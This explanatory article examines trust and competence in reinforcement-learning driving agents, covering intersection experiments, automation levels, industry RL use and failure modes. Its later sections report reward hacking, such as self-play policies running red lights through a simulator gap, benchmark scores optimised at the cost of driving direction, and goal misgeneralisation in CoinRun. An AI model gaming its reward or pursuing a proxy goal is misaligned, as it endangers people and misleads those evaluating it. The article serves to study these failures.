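# Trust in reinforcement learning agents that drive cars: what must be known about their competence

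## What do trust and competence mean for a driving agent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers apply RL to driving because nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation a car will meet. But since nobody wrote the rule that the trained agent follows, nobody can look up what it will do when a lorry sheds its load or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The agent may also have a good average score and still be unable to handle some situations, and on public roads such errors can kill. What people must know about the agent before relying on it depends on what "trust" and "competence" mean when the driver is a trained program.

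### Learning to cross an intersection

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained an agent for a single manoeuvre, which is simple enough to show every part of the method. A car stands at an intersection without traffic lights and has to cross, or turn, through moving traffic. Every fifth of a second (one time step), the agent receives a description of the scene, called the state. In the version that worked best, the state is a bird's-eye grid of 18 by 26 cells, and each occupied cell holds the heading and speed of the car in it. The agent then chooses one of two actions, "wait" or "go". After "go", the car drives all the way through, and the agent can't change its decision. A trial lasts at most 20 seconds.

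The reward function is the formula that scores the behaviour. The team gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step. Adding up the rewards of one trial gives the return, in which later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Traffic is partly random, so the same policy produces different returns on different trials. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all trials.

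Those three reward numbers determine how much the risk of a collision must fall to justify a longer wait. If we ignore discounting, one more second of waiting lowers the reward by 0.05, and the difference between crossing and colliding is 11. The extra second therefore raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 0.05/11, or about half a percentage point. Perhaps nobody on the team would have defended that threshold. Every reward function contains trade-offs of this kind, whether or not its designers worked them out.

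The learning itself runs through a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s. The early estimates are close to random. During training, a program compares the network's estimate for an action with a slightly better-informed figure, the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Over many trials, the penalty for a collision also lowers the estimate for the earlier decision to go. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Isele and colleagues ran 250,000 trials for each type of intersection, all in a traffic simulator because the agent learns about collisions by having them, which would endanger people on real roads.

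Designers choose all of these ingredients, and different choices make a different task. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, also had a simulated car cross an intersection without lights. Their state is 20 numbers giving the positions and velocities of five vehicles. The agent has nine actions, from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 4 m/s². The reward penalises departures from 5 m/s and closeness to other vehicles, with no separate term for a crash. The discount factor is 0.99 per quarter-second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about two thirds of an immediate one. The other vehicles hold a constant speed whatever the agent does, whereas other vehicles could brake in the simulator that Isele and colleagues used. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of competence at the other, even though an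 onlooker would describe both as "crossing an intersection".

### Who is driving, and where

How much we rely on a driving agent depends on who else is responsible for the car. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the system and the human divide the work. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises, watching the road and stepping in when the system errs. A Level 4 system does all the driving. If something fails, the system itself brings the car to a stable, low-risk stop, and the person inside is a passenger who may sleep. Waymo's driverless taxis are a common example of Level 4, as in Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take…* (2026).

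A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day and region. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Another is the airport shuttle on its own enclosed track, a decades-old kind of vehicle that the standard places at Level 4. Readers can therefore infer very little from the level alone about how hard the driving is. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft United Nations rules for automated driving, stresses that manufacturers must define the domain.

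The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, so a Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system. SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. Together, the level and domain are a claim about what the car is supposed to do and where, and anyone who relies on the car takes the risk that the claim is false.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

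The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of the one they trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work on automated vehicles builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It separates this attitude from reliance, which is what the person then does, such as switching the system on or getting into the car. Trust influences the decision to rely on a system but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to engage it.

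Trust in a car and the car's trustworthiness can change independently. An advertisement can raise trust without changing the car, and a faulty software release can make the car less trustworthy while its passengers feel as safe as before.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In overtrust, as Lee and See describe it, trust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours, while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, trust falls short of the capability and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefits those could have offered. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute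 SWOV, describes the same two problems for cars, where too much trust leads to hazardous use and too little forfeits potential safety benefits.

On this account, trust needs resolution and specificity as well as the right overall level. Resolution means that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the car's lane-keeping but doubts its left turns. If their trust also has high temporal specificity, it falls when rain starts and recovers when the rain stops.

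The philosophical literature also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a party that really is trustworthy. Trust can be either one without being the other. A passenger who has studied a car's long clean record may be fully justified in trusting it, even if the car will fail at the next roadworks. Evidence can directly provide only justification, so the kind of evidence matters a great deal.

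Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. Trusting a person means relying on them to be willing as well as able, and Annette Baier argued that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. If Baier is right, people rely on driving agents but never trust them in the full sense. The distinction matters little here, because both trust and reliance of this kind require competence. But motive is still relevant. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). For an RL agent, the purpose that shaped the behaviour is whatever the reward function rewards, which may differ from what passengers want. The process is a network of numerical weights that hardly anyone can interpret. People must therefore judge the agent mostly on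 performance, by watching what it does and inferring what else it could do.

### From performance to competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, thinks people are bad at making this inference about machines. In a March 2023 post, he wrote that we can watch a person do one task and guess their competence at a much larger set of tasks, but that a program's competence may be extremely narrow, in a way that a person's never is. Two months later he told *IEEE Spectrum* that "our models for generalizing from a performance to a competence" do not apply to AI systems. He had language models in mind, which have improved greatly since, but according to MIT News he has made the same point about robots in *Scientific American*.

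This is an experienced engineer's observation rather than an experimental result, but an ordinary driving test illustrates it. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and never checks what they would do about a loose horse or a fallen tree. The test works, to the extent that it does, because the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that a person who can manage a roundabout knows what a horse is. Nobody has that background knowledge about a network trained on 250,000 simulated turns.

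*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) opens with Brooks's remark and proposes a definition to replace the intuition. It defines competence as the degree to which an agent can meet an evaluator's standard for the outcomes of a given task in a given context (the surroundings, the hardware, the constraints). The evaluator may be a user, an engineer, a city official or another piece of software. For public roads, governments increasingly take this role. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

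Israelsen and colleagues use the running example of a doughnut truck that must reach its customers without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. Possible standards include the share of successful deliveries, the fraction of damaged doughnuts and the number of police tickets, which cover how the truck drives as well as whether it arrives. A proper statement of competence is then something like a product specification, such as that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at up to 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C.

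It follows that "Is this agent competent?" has no answer until someone supplies the standard and the context. The intersection experiments make this concrete. In the hardest scenario, six lanes of dense traffic, the wait-or-go agent got across in 98.46% of 10,000 trials and collided in 0.84%. Isele and colleagues compared it with a conventional hand-written rule based on the time left before a collision. The rule never collided, and it got across in only 39.2% of trials; in the rest, the car sat there until the time ran out. An evaluator who wants 95% of cars across within 20 seconds passes the learned agent and fails the rule. An evaluator who will not accept a single collision does the reverse. (The rule's clean record is partly by construction, since the team had tuned it to the lowest safety margin that gave zero collisions.)

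Competence depends just as much on context. Isele and colleagues blocked the view with 30-metre obstacles beside the road, doubled the traffic and stopped the other cars from braking. A wait-or-go agent trained for that setting collided in 29.2% of trials, though not all of this was due to the obstacles. Letting the agent also creep forward to get a better view reduced collisions to 7.1%.

Israelsen and colleagues trace such dependence to design assumptions, including some the designers never thought of. When any assumption fails, competence tends to drop, often drastically.

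### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a driving agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, whether routine or unusual, where an encounter is any event on the road that requires a response. A second agent never fails in routine encounters but fails in 10% of unusual ones, which make up 0.1% of the total. Both agents have the same average failure rate, since 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

| Failure rate | Even agent | Uneven agent |
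|---|---|---|
| Routine encounters | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Unusual encounters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Overall, if 0.1% of encounters are unusual | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall, if 1% of encounters are unusual | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

For the even agent, the only question is whether one failure in 10,000 is good enough. Restricting it to certain roads will not help, and a passenger has no reason to be warier at one moment than at another. The uneven agent could be an excellent driver in a domain that excludes the unusual encounters, if someone can identify them beforehand. In a city where those encounters are ten times as common, the same agent fails ten times as often, with no change to its software.

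The uneven agent also looks more reliable in routine encounters. Over 10,000 of them, an observer would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failure from the even agent and would be certain to see none from the uneven one. In fifty unusual encounters, the observer would have a 99.5% chance of seeing the uneven agent fail at least once, but would have to watch about 50,000 encounters in ordinary traffic to see fifty unusual ones.

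Real results can be lopsided in much this way. Across the five scenarios that Isele and colleagues tested with open views, the wait-or-go agents had 91 collisions in 50,000 trials, and 84 of the 91 came from the six-lane crossing. The average, 0.18%, describes none of the five. (The team trained a separate policy for each scenario, so this is unevenness in a method and not in one agent.)

A person deciding whether to rely on a driving agent may therefore want to know five different things about it.

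1. How well does it do on average? This is the failure rate over the mix of encounters that the agent will actually meet, and it says nothing about how the failures fall within that mix.

2. Where does it do well? Here the answer is a set of rates, one for each kind of situation, and it is what separates the even agent from the uneven one. It is also what anyone needs in order to draw a sensible operational design domain.

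3. How badly does it fail? The crossing agent lost 10 points for any collision, whether at walking pace or at the 45 mph limit. Neither its training nor its collision rate distinguished a dented bumper from a death.

4. Does it detect its own limits? If the uneven agent could recognise an unusual encounter and stop safely, most of its failures would turn into delays. Israelsen and colleagues developed their definitions in order to build self-assessment of this sort.

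5. Does the knowledge survive an update? More training produces a new policy, and the new one may be worse. Xie and Liu tested saved versions of each agent throughout training and kept the best, because the last was not reliably as good; the algorithm that needed the least data paid for it in stability. Evidence about an old version carries over to a new one only as far as someone can show that the two behave alike.

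## Where do self-driving cars use reinforcement learning?

Isele and colleagues' intersection agents drove only in a simulator. Several companies now report using RL to train software for real cars, and some of that software is in mass production. These companies typically use RL to refine a model that first learned to drive by copying people, and the refined model is one component of a larger driving system. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that sell them, and outsiders can check little of it.

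### First imitation, then reward

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, a navigation command and the car's motion directly into a planned path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these models, describes training them in two stages.

The first stage is imitation learning. Engineers show the network recorded scenes and adjust its weights until the path it plans is close to the one the human driver took. This needs no reward function and no simulated crashes. But human drivers rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back to it. A car that drifts a little soon reaches positions for which the network has almost no examples, and may then drift further. Closeness to the human path is also a crude measure of quality, because two planned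 paths can be equally close to it even though one makes the car brake hard for no reason.

In the second stage, post-training, the model learns from something other than the original demonstrations, often a reward. Ideally it drives in closed-loop simulation, where its actions change what happens next. The reward function covers collisions, progress, smoothness and so on. The general objective that Yang and colleagues give amounts to choosing the network's weights, θ, to maximise

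E[R(τ)] − λΩ(θ)

Here τ is a stretch of driving that the current policy produces, R(τ) is its return, and E[R(τ)] is the expected return, as in the intersection task. Ω(θ) measures how far the policy differs from a reference policy, usually the one learned by imitation, and λ is the penalty for each unit of difference.

A common choice for Ω is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action:

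KL = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Suppose in some scene the imitation policy slows down with probability 0.9 and keeps its speed with probability 0.1, and RL would move both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for the change is about 0.05 units of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than that.

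If λ is zero, only the reward function guides the policy, and if λ is very large, RL barely changes the policy. Designers need a value in between because their reward functions are incomplete. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a driver has yielded at the right moment. The imitation policy may have learned some of this from people. The choice of λ therefore reflects how much the designers trust their reward function over the human example.

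The starting policy also limits what a model can learn through RL. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy tries, so a model that never steers around an obstacle is never rewarded for it. Many methods sample several paths for one scene and learn from the differences in the paths' scores. In a routine scene, the scores are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. Some researchers therefore add risky scenes, recoveries from mistakes and moments when a human took over. This training changes the policy most in the kinds of difficult situations that the engineers thought to include.

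### One model before and after RL

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) measured what the second stage can add. They first trained a vision-language model of about one billion weights to imitate expert driving. They then froze it and used RL to train a small addition that shifts the planned path sideways at four points and adjusts the target speed. Both changes stay within fixed bounds, which keep the policy near its starting point without a penalty term. Training took about six days and used 100 million samples of experience from 64 copies of the CARLA driving simulator running at once.

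| Test in CARLA | Measure | Imitation only | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| longest6 v2: 36 routes of 1–2 km | Driving score | 18.43 | 39.89 |
| | Successful routes | 0% | 25% |
| | Average share of route completed | 21.17% | 47.24% |
| Bench2Drive: 220 routes of about 150 m | Driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| | Successful routes | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| | Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| | Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |

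(The Bench2Drive rows compare SimLingo, an imitation-trained model whose design CLEAR follows, with the version of CLEAR built on the same base network.)

RL more than doubled the driving score on the long routes, but the car still failed on 27 of the 36. On the short routes the average score barely changed, although the car got much better at giving way and much worse at handling traffic signs. A smaller run with 10 million samples failed to converge and scored 12.72 on the long routes, lower than the model it started from. All these driving tests were in simulation, and Shi and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for later work.

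### Learning without human demonstrations

Self-play skips the imitation stage. The agent learns from a random start, in traffic made up of copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way at Apple, in a simulator named GigaFlow. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated town, and one network of six million parameters controls them all. The reward function covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying lights and stop signs. The team varied the weight on each term from agent to agent, so that some drive cautiously and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. No agent can observe the others' reward weights, so each has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

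A full training run in the GigaFlow simulator covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $8,000, based on the developers' figure of less than $5 per million km. The resulting policy beat specialised systems on three benchmarks, two of them built from recorded real traffic. On one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the developers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In GigaFlow, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but the other road users were copies of the same policy.

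A policy trained only with copies of itself may settle on habits that no human driver shares, which Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call "alien driving conventions". Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found an example when they tried to follow GigaFlow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, where a human driver would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one case. The reward function did not include the lines, and copies of one policy can work out who goes first without them.

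The Tartu policies also ran some red lights without penalty by entering the intersection through the oncoming lane, where the simulator had no stop line. They scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with GigaFlow's 93, though their networks were a tenth of the size and were not trained on CARLA's maps. Sisask and colleagues want to put such a policy on the real streets of Tartu, but conclude that the collision rate is still too high.

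Some researchers have responded by making human driving part of training again. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for resembling a model of human traffic, which has much the same effect as the penalty Ω. Another obstacle is that GigaFlow's agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users as a list of numbers, which few if any onboard sensors can supply, according to *Pictura* (2026).

*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi, deals with the sensor problem by training two networks. The first, DriveRL, starts with random weights, learns by RL, and receives the scene as numbers. Recorded traffic supplies the opening scenes and the destinations, but DriveRL never copies the recorded driver. A second network then learns to reproduce DriveRL's paths from camera images alone.

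The best camera-only version scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, where the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The network scored higher overall because it made more progress, 92.5 against 87.5. The humans had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable road, while the network scored 99.2 and 99.4. In this test, the model plans only once, for a few seconds of driving, and other road users don't react.

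Xiaomi also tried DriveRL in real traffic, on a small fleet of vehicles, after retraining it with self-play on the company's own driving logs. Separate onboard modules for detection, mapping and navigation supplied its inputs, so the trial did not test the camera-only network. Xiaomi describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road but does not report the mileage or the number of human interventions or collisions. The trial shows that a policy trained without human demonstrations can control a real car in dense traffic, but how often it fails there is unknown. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the company also uses self-play to train autonomous lorries.

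### What the companies say they use

Waymo's own *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three programs, all adapted from one large model, that produce and test the driving of its taxis. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings that respond to what the Driver does, and the Critic evaluates the driving and identifies problems. RL takes place in what Waymo calls the inner learning loop, where it trains the Driver in the Simulator. In a slower outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving from the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests the result before release.

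The large version of the Driver is too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller network to copy it. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the paths this network proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that this layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as RL. Waymo does not explain in either post what RL does in that layer, or how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from RL rather than imitation.

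The Chinese supplier Momenta sells driver assistance, which a human has to supervise. In August 2025, Momenta (2025) announced that its R6 model would debut in a Buick saloon and called it the first mass-produced system in China to use RL in an end-to-end framework. The company says its data consists of 70 million clips and over 3 billion km of real driving. In April 2026, Momenta (2026) announced mass production of the successor, R7. Its engineers first train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on recordings of real driving. They then run RL inside the world model, using it as a closed-loop simulator. By April 2026, more than 800,000 vehicles carried a Momenta system, up from nearly 300,000 a year earlier, but that count covers all versions, not just R7.

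Tesla has disclosed less about its use of RL. The April 2026 release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 system, list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training (reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update*, 2026). The June notes include the same line (Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026). *Article 39*, Tesla's submission seeking approval in Europe, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The two descriptions are compatible if Tesla follows the usual sequence of imitation and then RL.

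NVIDIA says it post-trained Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model, with RL. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the Alpamayo design as two networks, one that writes out reasons for a driving decision and another that uses those reasons and the scene to produce a path. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion*, Alpamayo models are used to train smaller production networks and do not usually run in cars themselves. NVIDIA says its production software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end network with a parallel classical safety system.

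Wayve, a British company, began with RL on a real car. Its first demonstration system learned to drive in a day, with occasional corrections from a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. In the funding announcement *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan says Wayve plans commercial robotaxi trials in 2026 and supervised software in consumer cars from 2027. The announcement promotes end-to-end learning, but it is unclear from that term how much RL the current product uses.

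### The dispute over a single network

In its August post, Waymo also argues against driving with a single network that turns raw images into steering commands, because it is hard to see how such a network reaches its decisions and therefore hard to understand its failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best AI models still hallucinate, that a car has no refresh button, and that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale.

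The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo also favours a few large networks over many small ones and trains its whole model end to end. But Waymo's model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout. Other software can use these to check a proposed path, and Waymo considers that check essential.

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end route. Tesla and Wayve had explained their reasons before Waymo's post appeared. In a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, argued that training a single network improves perception, planning and control together, whereas rival systems split them into separate modules. He gave the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.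 A network can learn such trade-offs from human drivers, he wrote, and so learn "values that are aligned with what humans value". Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes the huge hand-written programs of 2017, in which engineers tried to cover every unusual situation. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, bet that a learned system would generalise better.

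Neither side has published a comparison of the same fleet with and without the extra structure, which would settle the matter. Waymo gives no figures for the end-to-end systems it tried, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with such a long head start. Elluswamy's point about human values is an argument for imitation, so it supports an RL-trained network only to the extent that the RL stage preserves what the network learned from people. That depends on the reward function and on how close training keeps the policy to its starting point.

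Waymo's argument also has a gap, because a checker that relies on the same faulty picture of the road as the Driver may approve the same bad path. A second check still seems safer until someone shows that a single network can do without one, and NVIDIA has also included one in the Mercedes. In Tesla's supervised product, the person behind the wheel serves as the check.

### What a fleet's record is evidence of

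None of these commercial products has an RL policy driving on its own. The RL-trained part belongs to a larger system, and sometimes it is a smaller network trained to copy the original RL policy. A fleet's crash record is therefore direct evidence about the whole system but only indirect evidence about the policy.

Waymo's driving record is only indirect evidence of its policy's competence. Suppose that a policy proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and that a validation layer blocks 99 out of 100 of them. One dangerous path then gets through every million miles. A policy that proposes dangerous paths ten times as often, behind a layer that blocks 999 out of 1,000, produces the same record. Telling the two apart requires a count of the blocked paths, which neither of Waymo's posts provides. The record does put some limit on how bad the policy can be, because a car could hardly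 work as a taxi if the layer kept blocking its planned paths.

With driver assistance, the human driver stops many of the software's unsafe actions. Tesla defends its product by arguing that its collision figures reflect the driver, the driver-monitoring system and the software together, and that judging the product on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent it. By the same reasoning, those figures can't be used to judge how the software would drive unsupervised.

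The record that matters to a passenger is that of the whole system. But after an update or a move to another city, the policy can make new mistakes, and the old record can't show how many of them the safety layer would block.

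## Why can an agent with high scores still be incompetent?

A driving policy can score well and still make serious mistakes. The reward function may leave out something important, or training may rarely reach the situations where the policy is weak. The policy may also have learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An average score can hide rare weaknesses, and repeating the same training can produce a policy with different faults.

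### The reward function leaves things out

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the known cases into two overlapping groups, those where the scoring rule is flawed and those where the simulated world has a gap. The Tartu policies that ran red lights exploited such a gap.

People can find some flaws in a reward function before any training by calculating what it rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) did this for published research on RL for driving. It compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which the car drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the trip with the crash the higher score. This can happen when a car earns reward for every metre of progress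 and the penalty for a collision is too small to cancel that reward.

To test the other two as well, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward function scored driving no higher than staying parked. If p is the chance of a successful trip, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and G is the total reward for a trip.

The same calculation works for the intersection agent, which received +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Suppose that crossing and colliding both take five seconds, and ignore discounting. A successful crossing then scores 0.75, a collision scores −10.25, and waiting until the 20-second trial ends scores −1. If going carries a 10% risk of a collision, its expected return is

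0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−10.25) = −0.35

which is better than −1. Going outscores waiting out the trial until the risk reaches 1.75/11, or about 16%. The trained agent did much better than this, because it could usually wait a few seconds for a safer gap. But if no safer gap came, the reward function would favour a manoeuvre that ends in a crash one time in ten.

Knox and colleagues converted each break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

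These figures need some care, because one of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, and a task that consists only of a dangerous crossing will look worse per kilometre than a whole journey. A policy trained with such a reward function may also crash far less often than the break-even point, since every crash lowers its score. But the score would still favour driving even at a crash rate that no passenger would tolerate.

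Designers have a reason to keep the collision penalty low early in training. The agent crashes constantly at that stage, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

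*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of such adjustment. A large reward for speed produced highway cars that accelerated constantly and soon crashed. With a smaller reward, the cars lasted longer before crashing but got stuck changing lanes endlessly, so the researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. This process fixes only the faults that someone notices, so a fault that never appears in the test runs stays in the reward function. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, some of which are impractical for a task as complex as driving.

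Recent driving models show the same problem in a subtler form, because researchers now often use a benchmark's score as the reward. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined the original score of NAVSIM, the benchmark on which Xiaomi's network outscored human drivers. For each planned path, the score is

collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

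where each term lies between 0 and 1. The formula gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on every scored quality, except that one path in each pair ran against the traffic direction for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

They then compared driving models before and after RL. RL raised the score of the smaller ReCogDrive model, which was trained on that score, from 0.863 to 0.905. But its rating for driving in the correct direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and the jitter in its planned headings more than tripled. The comfort term captured little of this jitter because the benchmark's simulated controller smooths the path before scoring it. The decline in direction was small, and another model, NoRD, improved on all three measures, though it had more room to improve because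 it started from a weaker imitation policy. Optimising an incomplete score therefore doesn't always damage what the score omits, but we can't tell from a higher score alone whether it has.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

The NAVSIM score measures a single four-second plan. A car on the road replans many times, each time from wherever the previous plan has taken it. Zhu and colleagues tested how this replanning affects the model Qwen-Drive in 288 scenes from a set of difficult cases, having it make a new plan every half-second for four seconds.

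| How the simulator moves the car | Road departures, imitation only | Road departures, with RL |
|---|---|---|
| A controller steers the car along the plan | 66 | 27 |
| The car follows the plan exactly | 26 | 111 |

RL made the model much better with the controller and much worse without it. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of the RL model's plans had the car slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment, so the car kept postponing its braking. Real cars need a controller, so the results with one are closer to how they drive. Still, changing the controller could remove the benefit of RL even if the policy stayed the same.

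Small errors can accumulate. A policy that makes five decisions a second makes 3,000 in ten minutes. If one decision in 1,000 is slightly wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of a ten-minute drive without an error is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The outcome of nearly every drive therefore depends on whether the policy has learned to recover from errors.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) examined how well SimLingo, a driving model trained by imitation, was prepared for its own mistakes. SimLingo's training data contained few near-collisions, but they happened often when it drove in closed-loop simulation, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. Zhong and colleagues then let the model drive and had a stronger program, which could read the exact positions of other road users, demonstrate what to do in the situations the model had reached. After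 further training on these demonstrations, the share of moments within 0.1 seconds of a collision fell by 45%, and the driving score on long routes rose from 22 to 45.

An RL agent gets this kind of practice automatically because it trains on the consequences of its own actions. But it also stops collecting data about any action it stops taking. If an unlucky early crash lowers its estimate of a good manoeuvre's value, the agent will choose that manoeuvre less often and have fewer chances to correct the estimate.

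As an agent becomes safer, it also has fewer failures to learn from. At the six-lane crossing, the trained agent collided about once in 120 trials. An agent ten times as safe would collide about once in 1,200. According to *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), rare critical events in training provide little information about most of the situations the policy visits, yet the few failures cause most of the variation in its returns. A policy that avoids a dangerous situation throughout training may learn almost nothing about what to do when another driver forces it into one.

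### The agent may learn a different goal

An agent may learn to pursue something other than what its designers wanted if the two always occurred together during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even if the reward function is correct and the agent has practised in thousands of different settings.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a further test, they let the character pass through the end wall,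 and it continued to the right in all 114 cases.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. The baseline, which indicates how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, was 55.50%. A tester who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

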